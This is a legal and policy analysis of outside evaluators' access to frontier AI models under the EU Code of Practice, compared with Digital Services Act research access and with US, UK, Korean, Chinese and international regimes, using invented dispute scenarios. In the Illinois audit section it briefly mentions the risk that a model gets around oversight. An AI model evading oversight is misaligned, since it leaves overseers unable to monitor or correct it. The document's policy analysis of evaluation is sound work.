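The Code puts legal pressure on signatories, but it does not entitle any particular evaluator to test a model. It is a form of co-regulation, in which lawmakers set binding duties, companies and other interested parties help write the details in a code, and a public authority checks the results. Under pure self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and nobody outside it can enforce them.

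A statutory right of access is an entitlement in legislation that its holder or a regulator can enforce against the provider. How close the Code comes to that depends on whether the provider is bound, who can enforce the commitment, and whether any particular evaluator is entitled to access. A binding, enforceable rule doesn't necessarily give an individual a right of access. For example, a restaurant must follow hygiene rules and an inspector can close it, but a customer has no right to inspect the kitchen.

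### Why the commitments resemble law

The AI Act duties behind the Code bind every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it signs. Until there is a harmonised standard to follow instead, a company that leaves the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2).

The Commission and the AI Board must also regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants achieve the codes' objectives, under Article 56(6) as reworded in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 89(1), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office take the actions necessary to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, including their adherence to approved codes.

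Under Article 101, the Commission must also take into account commitments made in relevant codes of practice when it sets a fine, but the article does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. Suppose a provider infringes Article 55 by failing to assess a dangerous cyber capability properly. If it had given qualified outsiders a month to test the model and they had missed the capability too, it could cite this as evidence of care. If it had promised an outside test but skipped it, it would struggle to describe the failure as an honest oversight. The Commission could reasonably be more lenient in the first case than in the second.

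Lawyers may also interpret the Code much as they interpret legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk inside the company, in this way. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a provision practical effect.

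The study does not cover the evaluator duties, but its methods would help interpret them. For example, a company could not plausibly claim that zero was an "adequate number" of evaluators, because Measure 3.5 would then have no effect. Samwald and colleagues also built purposive interpretation into the chapter. However, lawyers use similar methods on private contracts, so the study is better evidence that the Code's words have a definite meaning than that anyone can enforce them.

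Together, these points are good reasons to think that signatories are bound in practice. The Code works much like a regulator's guidance on a broad legal duty. A company may ignore such guidance only if it can defend a different approach.

### Why they fall short of rights

Signing the Code is less binding than signing a contract. In its July 2025 invitation, the European Commission described a signature as a signal of the provider's "intent to adhere". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* concludes that the Code does not create legally binding obligations.

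Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could appoint every evaluator the Code requires and still infringe Article 55. It could also break its promise to evaluators without infringing the Act, if its other work was enough to assess and mitigate the risk.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved the Code slightly further from legislation by using the Omnibus to remove the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, which harmonised standards can provide, a regulator starts by assuming that a company complies.

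The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, six days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists, but the recitals state that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. They cite Article 54(2) for this, evidently by mistake, because Article 54 is about authorised representatives.

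Evaluators also lack a complaint procedure of their own. The Commission introduced three complaint routes, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, and the Act has a fourth through national authorities.

| Route | Who can use it | Use to an evaluator refused access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Individuals and organisations | None, because it excludes Articles 53 to 55 |
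| Channel for downstream providers | Companies whose AI systems contain another provider's model | None, unless the evaluator is also such a company |
| Whistleblower tool | Eligible professionals, anonymously | Possible if the evaluator worked for the provider |
| Complaint to a national market surveillance authority | Anyone who suspects an infringement of the Act | Indirect, because the Commission supervises model providers |

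The exclusion in the first row comes from the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The second row follows Article 89(2), which gives downstream providers the right to complain. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. An evaluator that sells software built on the model might qualify as a downstream provider, but it would still have to allege an infringement of the Act, and a refusal of access under the Code is not automatically an infringement.

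Even downstream providers have only a right to complain, not to a particular outcome. According to Mondaq, a complaint does not determine liability or impose sanctions, but a well-supported one can give the AI Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

The last route is a complaint to a national market surveillance authority, set out in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). Anyone can file one, but the authority cannot itself order a model provider to do anything under these rules. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate at the request of such an authority or on its own initiative. Evaluators can therefore write to the Office, but it doesn't have to act on what they send.

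The bigger obstacle to an individual claim is that the Code's duties don't entitle any one evaluator to access. Before release, the signatory chooses its evaluators. After release, it must give access to an adequate number of evaluators, which it can do without accepting any particular applicant. A qualified evaluator could therefore be left out even if the AI Office fully enforced the Code.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

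Meta refused to sign the Code partly because it saw the Code as overreach. The objection has some basis in the AI Act, because Article 55(1) requires model evaluations but not outside evaluators, and Recital 114 presents outside testing as one of two options. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a separate duty.

Still, Appendix 3.5 has a reasonable basis for making outside testing the default, because codes are meant to specify procedures for assessing systemic risk and the recital at least mentions independent testing.

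Measure 3.5 goes further beyond the Act's wording than the pre-release evaluation duty does. Recital 114 does not mention free access for researchers who choose their own questions, a ban on retaliation or a limit on how long a provider can delay publication. These provisions help a provider learn about risks after release, but it could plausibly monitor its model without them.

Paul, Weiss quotes a description of the Code as guidance for meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This probably means that the Code describes one acceptable way to comply and leaves others open, since Article 55(2) expressly allows alternative means. It could also mean that the Act already requires everything in the Code, in which case Meta would owe evaluators the same access as OpenAI does.

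The Commission's finding that the Code is adequate also fits this reading, because the measures can be adequate without each one being necessary.

Meta is therefore right that the Code contains measures the Act does not spell out, but Meta did not have to sign. Its objection would be much stronger if the AI Office automatically treated a non-signatory's lack of outside evaluators as an infringement. The Office should instead ask whether the company's own tests were adequate for the risk. A company may find that hard to show for the most capable models without any outside check.

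### Three disputes

The difference between a commitment and a right is clearest when something goes wrong. The following cases are invented.

A university team applies to test a company's released model for cyber offence. The team meets every published criterion, but the company rejects it without giving a reason.

If the commitments work like law, the AI Office can ask how the company applied its criteria and how many evaluators it accepted. A company that had accepted nobody would have failed to follow Measure 3.5, but one that had accepted five other teams could have met it in full. The rejected team could not insist on a place in either case. The team's position would be weaker before the model's release, because the company would not have to consider applications under published criteria.

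The team should send the Office the company's criteria, its own application and the refusal. One rejection proves little, but similar rejections of several critical researchers would suggest that the company was not applying its criteria.

Suppose an evaluator meets all five conditions for protection against retaliation, but after she publishes, the company sues her for breaching its terms of service.

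The AI Office could treat the lawsuit as a failure to follow the Code and ask the company to explain it, but the Act gives the Office no power to stop a private lawsuit. The researcher would have to defend herself in court. She could argue that the company had publicly consented to her testing, or that it should not be allowed to go back on a promise she had relied on. Many legal systems recognise such arguments, but her chances would depend on which country's law applied. AI companies' terms often specify the law of an American state, where a judge might be unfamiliar with the Code.

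The Code could help an individual evaluator more in this dispute than in the other two. She only needs a court to accept the company's promise as a defence, not to order access. She would be much safer if her access agreement repeated that promise, because she could then rely on an ordinary contract. Evaluators should ask for this before they begin testing, and a signatory that intends to keep the promise has little reason to refuse.

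**A signatory withdraws.** A company leaves the Code a week after a critical report and closes every outside evaluator's account.

The European Commission does not mention a notice period for withdrawing from the Code. A company that withdrew would still have to comply with Article 55, and its withdrawal would not excuse an earlier infringement of the Act. But if it replaced the outside evaluators with a larger internal team, it could cite Recital 114's reference to internal testing. The evaluators could not use the Code to get their accounts back.

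The chapter does not address withdrawal from the Code, so it is also unclear whether a company that leaves must still keep its promise not to retaliate against evaluators for work they have already done. It should, because they tested the model while the promise was in force. A contract with a fixed end date would solve both problems, provided the company could not cancel it by leaving the Code.

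### Researchers' right to platform data

The EU already has something closer to a statutory right of access, but to data rather than AI models. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health.

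The researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure. It also checks that the project needs the data, and the researcher must commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

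The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it does not have the data or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the request. This process is much better for a critical researcher than Measure 3.5, because the platform doesn't choose who qualifies. Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025.

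Even so, researchers do not fully control this right. The coordinator makes the formal request, so a researcher depends on the regulator's judgement and speed. Article 40(12) is more direct because it requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, without a request from a coordinator. In February 2025, a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X (formerly Twitter) to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International such data before the German election. An interim order does not settle the law, but it shows that a researcher can at least ask a court to order access.

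Public enforcement has been slower. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to public data. A two-year delay is long for a platform study and would make access useless for most model evaluations.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers data, but not a helpful-only version of a model or time to test it, so it does not fill the gap in the AI Act. The two laws overlap when a platform contains a chatbot. Under the Omnibus, the Digital Services Act's rules on risk assessment, mitigation and audits are the starting point for assessing AI systems built into very large platforms. Researchers could presumably use Article 40 to study how people used such a chatbot, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to test the underlying model.

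### The Code of Practice on Disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, an older voluntary code, shows what can happen to researchers when a company loses interest. It began in 2018, and a stronger version followed in June 2022. Signatories could choose which commitments to accept. The research commitments included providing automated access to public data and supporting an independent body that would vet researchers who needed more sensitive data.

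Twitter signed the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation. In February 2023, while still a signatory, it announced that it would end free access to the interface that many researchers used to collect posts. It left the code that May. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that Twitter's obligations remained because the Digital Services Act would soon make fighting disinformation a legal duty.

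The companies that stayed did not fully keep their promises either. In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, reviewed the work of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024. It found consistent gaps between what they had committed to and what they had done, including on access for researchers. Signatories to a voluntary code may therefore fail to provide good access, even when they report regularly on their progress.

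The disinformation code became more demanding in July 2025, when it took effect as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms that sign it must now have independent auditors check their commitments every year. According to the Act's recitals, the Commission may also consider an unexplained refusal to participate when deciding whether a platform has broken the law. The AI Code has no comparable annual audit.

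| | AI Code, Measure 3.5 | Disinformation code of 2022 | Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers get | Access to released models and helpful-only versions | Mainly platform data | Internal platform data |
| Who selects them | The signatory | The platform, with an independent body planned for sensitive data | A national regulator |
| Can the company leave? | Yes | Yes | No |
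| Direct fine for refusing access | No | No | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

After X withdrew from a code, the Commission could still fine the company over researchers' access, but only because the Digital Services Act had its own rule on that access. The AI Act has no equivalent rule that would apply to an AI developer that left the General-Purpose AI Code.

Lawmakers could add a statutory right of access modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The AI Office, or a body it appointed, would decide which evaluators qualified. The developer could object only on specific grounds, such as security, and would then have to offer a safer form of access, for example on its own premises. Evaluators would no longer need the developer to choose them, and they would keep their access if it left the Code. The rule would need much shorter deadlines than platform researchers have faced. It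 would also need stricter security, because a leaked helpful-only model could do more damage than most leaked platform data.

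## How other frontier AI regimes handle outside evaluation

No American frontier AI law gives evaluators a right of access either. California and New York require large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer follows the law and its own safety policy, and might never test a model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models, but only when developers agree.

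### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, while an audit checks whether a company follows a set of rules, which it may have written itself.

Suppose a developer promises in its policy to run one internal hacking test before each release and to delay any model that scores above 80. A model scores 60, the developer files the result, and the auditor confirms that the developer followed its policy. The test may still have been too easy, or the staff may have prompted the model badly. An evaluator who worked with the model for a few weeks might discover either problem, but an auditor who only reads the records probably would not.

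An audit can also find things that an evaluation misses. The company's records may show that a manager skipped a required approval or that staff gave an internal version of the model more permissions than the policy allows. An evaluator who receives a finished model can't tell whether either happened.

The Code requires outside evaluation of models, while Illinois's rules and the White House accord mainly concern audits. New York's rules apply from 1 January 2027. The table compares the regimes.

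| | EU Code | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | UK and US testing agreements | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, for each systemic risk, with exemptions | No, but the developer must disclose their involvement | No, but the developer must disclose their involvement and have an annual audit | Only if the developer agrees | No, but an outsider assesses the company's controls |
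| Who chooses the outsider? | The signatory | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer decides whether to admit the institute | The company |
| Access | Adequate for the test, with a helpful-only version if one exists | Unspecified | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Negotiated | Unspecified |
| Security conditions | Information security, confidentiality, some background checks | Unspecified | Can include on-site review and limits on notes and copies | Negotiated | Unspecified |
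| Who sees the results? | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public and state authorities, with redactions | The developer and the institute, which may publish | A committee of the company's board |
| Protection for the outsider | A conditional promise not to retaliate after release | None specific to evaluators | None specific to auditors | None in law | None |
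| Maximum sanction | €15 million or 3% of turnover, but only for breaching the AI Act | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | None | None |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can still release the model on the day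 it discloses this.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Cooley (2026) notes in comparing the three state laws.

The public may still learn more about outside testing from these laws than from the Code. Under the Code, a developer that uses no outside evaluator explains why to the AI Office, and can leave that explanation out of any published summary. In California, a developer must publicly disclose its evaluators' involvement, but it does not have to give their names, the dates of their tests or the version of the model they tested.

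Other frontier AI regimes protect mostly employees against retaliation. According to Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and seek an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The Code's promise to outside evaluators, who are not employees, is therefore unusual even with its conditions.

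### California's rules for evaluators

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating the people who check AI companies. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must develop the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation. These procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

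Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of releasing a model. A developer may still want an audit, because one that follows a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model.

The independence criteria in California's SB 813 closely resemble the Code's definition. Under SB 813, an organisation must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The Code also rules out financial dependence. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates, provided it does not depend on the result, and requires the organisation to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would fail the Code's test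 but might pass SB 813's.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term in the same way, a non-profit that measures a model's hacking ability would not have to register unless it also checked the company's compliance.

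A registered auditor may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned moves to the company for 12 months after an audit, and would have barred auditors from assessing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Bak-Coleman criticised a case at METR in which an evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. The final rule, though weaker than the earlier version, would prohibit this if the assessment counted as a covered audit.

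AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against their employees for whistleblowing. The digest mentions no equivalent protection for auditors against retaliation by the developer.

California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful models, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

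### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. The law uses the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and requires the same kind of disclosure about evaluators. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

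Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The bill doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict taking notes, copying documents or removing them. These precautions are sensible for the most sensitive files, but an auditor who couldn't take notes on anything would struggle to write a detailed report. The Commission's rules for its own evaluations under the AI Act expressly prohibit restrictions that obstruct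 the evaluation, but the bill has no equivalent rule for audits.

The report must cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. This is much more than the public is entitled to see under the Code.

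The audit can also cover models that a developer never releases, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and that framework has to address the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Code's duty to use outside evaluators before release does not apply to internal-only models.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the framework. It has to describe its approach to using third parties, but the bill does not prescribe how many to use or what to give them. A company can therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment serves only to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California lawmaker, worries instead that companies will test models mainly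 to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both concerns are plausible, and the remedy for both is to specify what the outside evaluator must be able to examine.

According to DLA Piper (2026), two US federal lawmakers have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law.

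### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models themselves. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute has tested models from both companies. Their evaluators often have government security expertise that private evaluators would find hard to match.

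But a developer can decline. The British institute was reportedly excluded from testing Mythos 5.1 before release, and it had no legal power to demand access.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, each signatory promised to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This is closer to an audit than to a model evaluation, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

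Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves open making the measures law.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies whose systems were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The Act encourages voluntary verification and certification but does not require these companies to use independent evaluators. Administrative fines are at most 30 million won, less than €20,000.

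China relies on state review. Under interim rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. It can assess the service itself or hire a third party, and the internet regulator's local offices review the filing. This process gives officials more control over a release than the AI Office has, but it does not give independent researchers access. The reviews focus largely on prohibited content, so passing one reveals little about whether a model could help someone break into a network.

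### One model under each regime

Suppose a signatory of the Code with annual revenue of $20 billion releases a model in March 2028 that solves twice as many hacking tasks as its previous one. The developer's own staff have tested a helpful-only version, but outside evaluators get only the customer version, which refuses most of the tasks.

In the EU, the developer has very probably failed to follow the Code. The higher scores rule out the exemption for similarly safe models, unless another reference model fits. Evaluators should therefore get a helpful-only version if one exists. The AI Office could spot the problem by comparing internal and external access in the Model Report. The Commission could then demand an explanation or test the helpful-only version itself. A fine would still require a breach of the AI Act, such as an inadequate overall assessment of cyber risk. Once the model was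 on the market, the developer would also have to give the researchers it selected access to the helpful-only version.

The refusal would be lawful in California and New York. The developer would have to disclose the extent to which outsiders took part, but a statement such as "two independent organisations tested the model for cyber risk" might be enough. California's designated verification organisations could not demand access, because the developer does not have to hire one.

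In Illinois, the consequences of refusing to give outside testers a helpful-only version would depend on what the developer's framework had promised. If the framework promised that access, the refusal would breach it, and the auditor should report the breach. The state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.005% of the developer's annual revenue. If the framework promised only "appropriate external testing", the auditor might find no breach. The developer could still violate the bill by claiming that outsiders had shown the model to be safe, because the bill prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Evaluators could not sue under the bill, which creates no private right of action.

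The British and American institutes could refuse to test the customer version alone, or test it and report the limitation if their agreement allowed. They could not force the developer to hand over the other version. The White House accord does not require a model evaluation of this kind, so an auditor could find every control working as intended without one.

South Korea's ministry could examine the company's own risk assessment and order corrections. The Chinese authorities could reject the filing for a public service, but they would have little reason to do so over an evaluator's complaint.

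The developer would therefore face questions about this refusal mainly in Europe. That is an important advantage of the Code.

### The joint statement and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and lists the first signatories, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, Jefferson Public Radio reported, citing the Finnish foreign ministry.

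The leaders want models to undergo compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have "sufficient access" to judge the risks. This is close to the Code's pre-release duty, but the leaders ask companies to include these measures in their own safety protocols, and the statement does not commit any country to pass a law. The leaders also ask UN members to explore the idea of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

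Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is weaker on this point. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators four days could argue that four days is its existing practice. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories commit more firmly to meeting recognised safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but they do not say who must arrange it.

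Developers signed the declaration, which is its one advantage over the September statement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. BetaKit also notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

Governments that signed also promised confidential whistleblowing channels for employees and "other relevant stakeholders." If they read that phrase broadly, evaluators could use the channels to report a developer without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

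### Whether one regime accepts another's evaluators

None of these regimes formally recognises evaluators approved by another. The Code has no list of approved evaluators that other regimes could use, and the AI Office's planned scoring system is for its own supervision of providers.

The Paris Declaration could make evaluation results easier to reuse. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. They also recognised the role of the international network of AI institutes in making methods more comparable. If two evaluators report the same test in the same way, a regulator can more easily judge work done for another country, though it would still have to decide whether each evaluator was independent.

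California leaves the most room for recognizing reports prepared for other regimes. Under SB 813, the agency must, as far as practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. The law does not limit this to American reports, so an evaluator might be able to submit work done under the Code. The similar definitions of independence would help, but California would still need evidence of expertise, and the AI Office would still need to check for financial dependence.

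Illinois is more restrictive. A developer can satisfy the state's law by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated, but the bill offers no such option for foreign rules. Even if it did, an outside evaluation under the Code would not replace the Illinois audit, because the two check different things.

O'Shaughnessy expects an international framework to be very hard to create before the United States has its own. California and the AI Office could start sooner by agreeing on a common disclosure form that covers evaluators' funding, ownership, recent jobs and security. Each authority could then apply its own rules to the same facts, and a small evaluator would not have to prove its independence from scratch in every jurisdiction.
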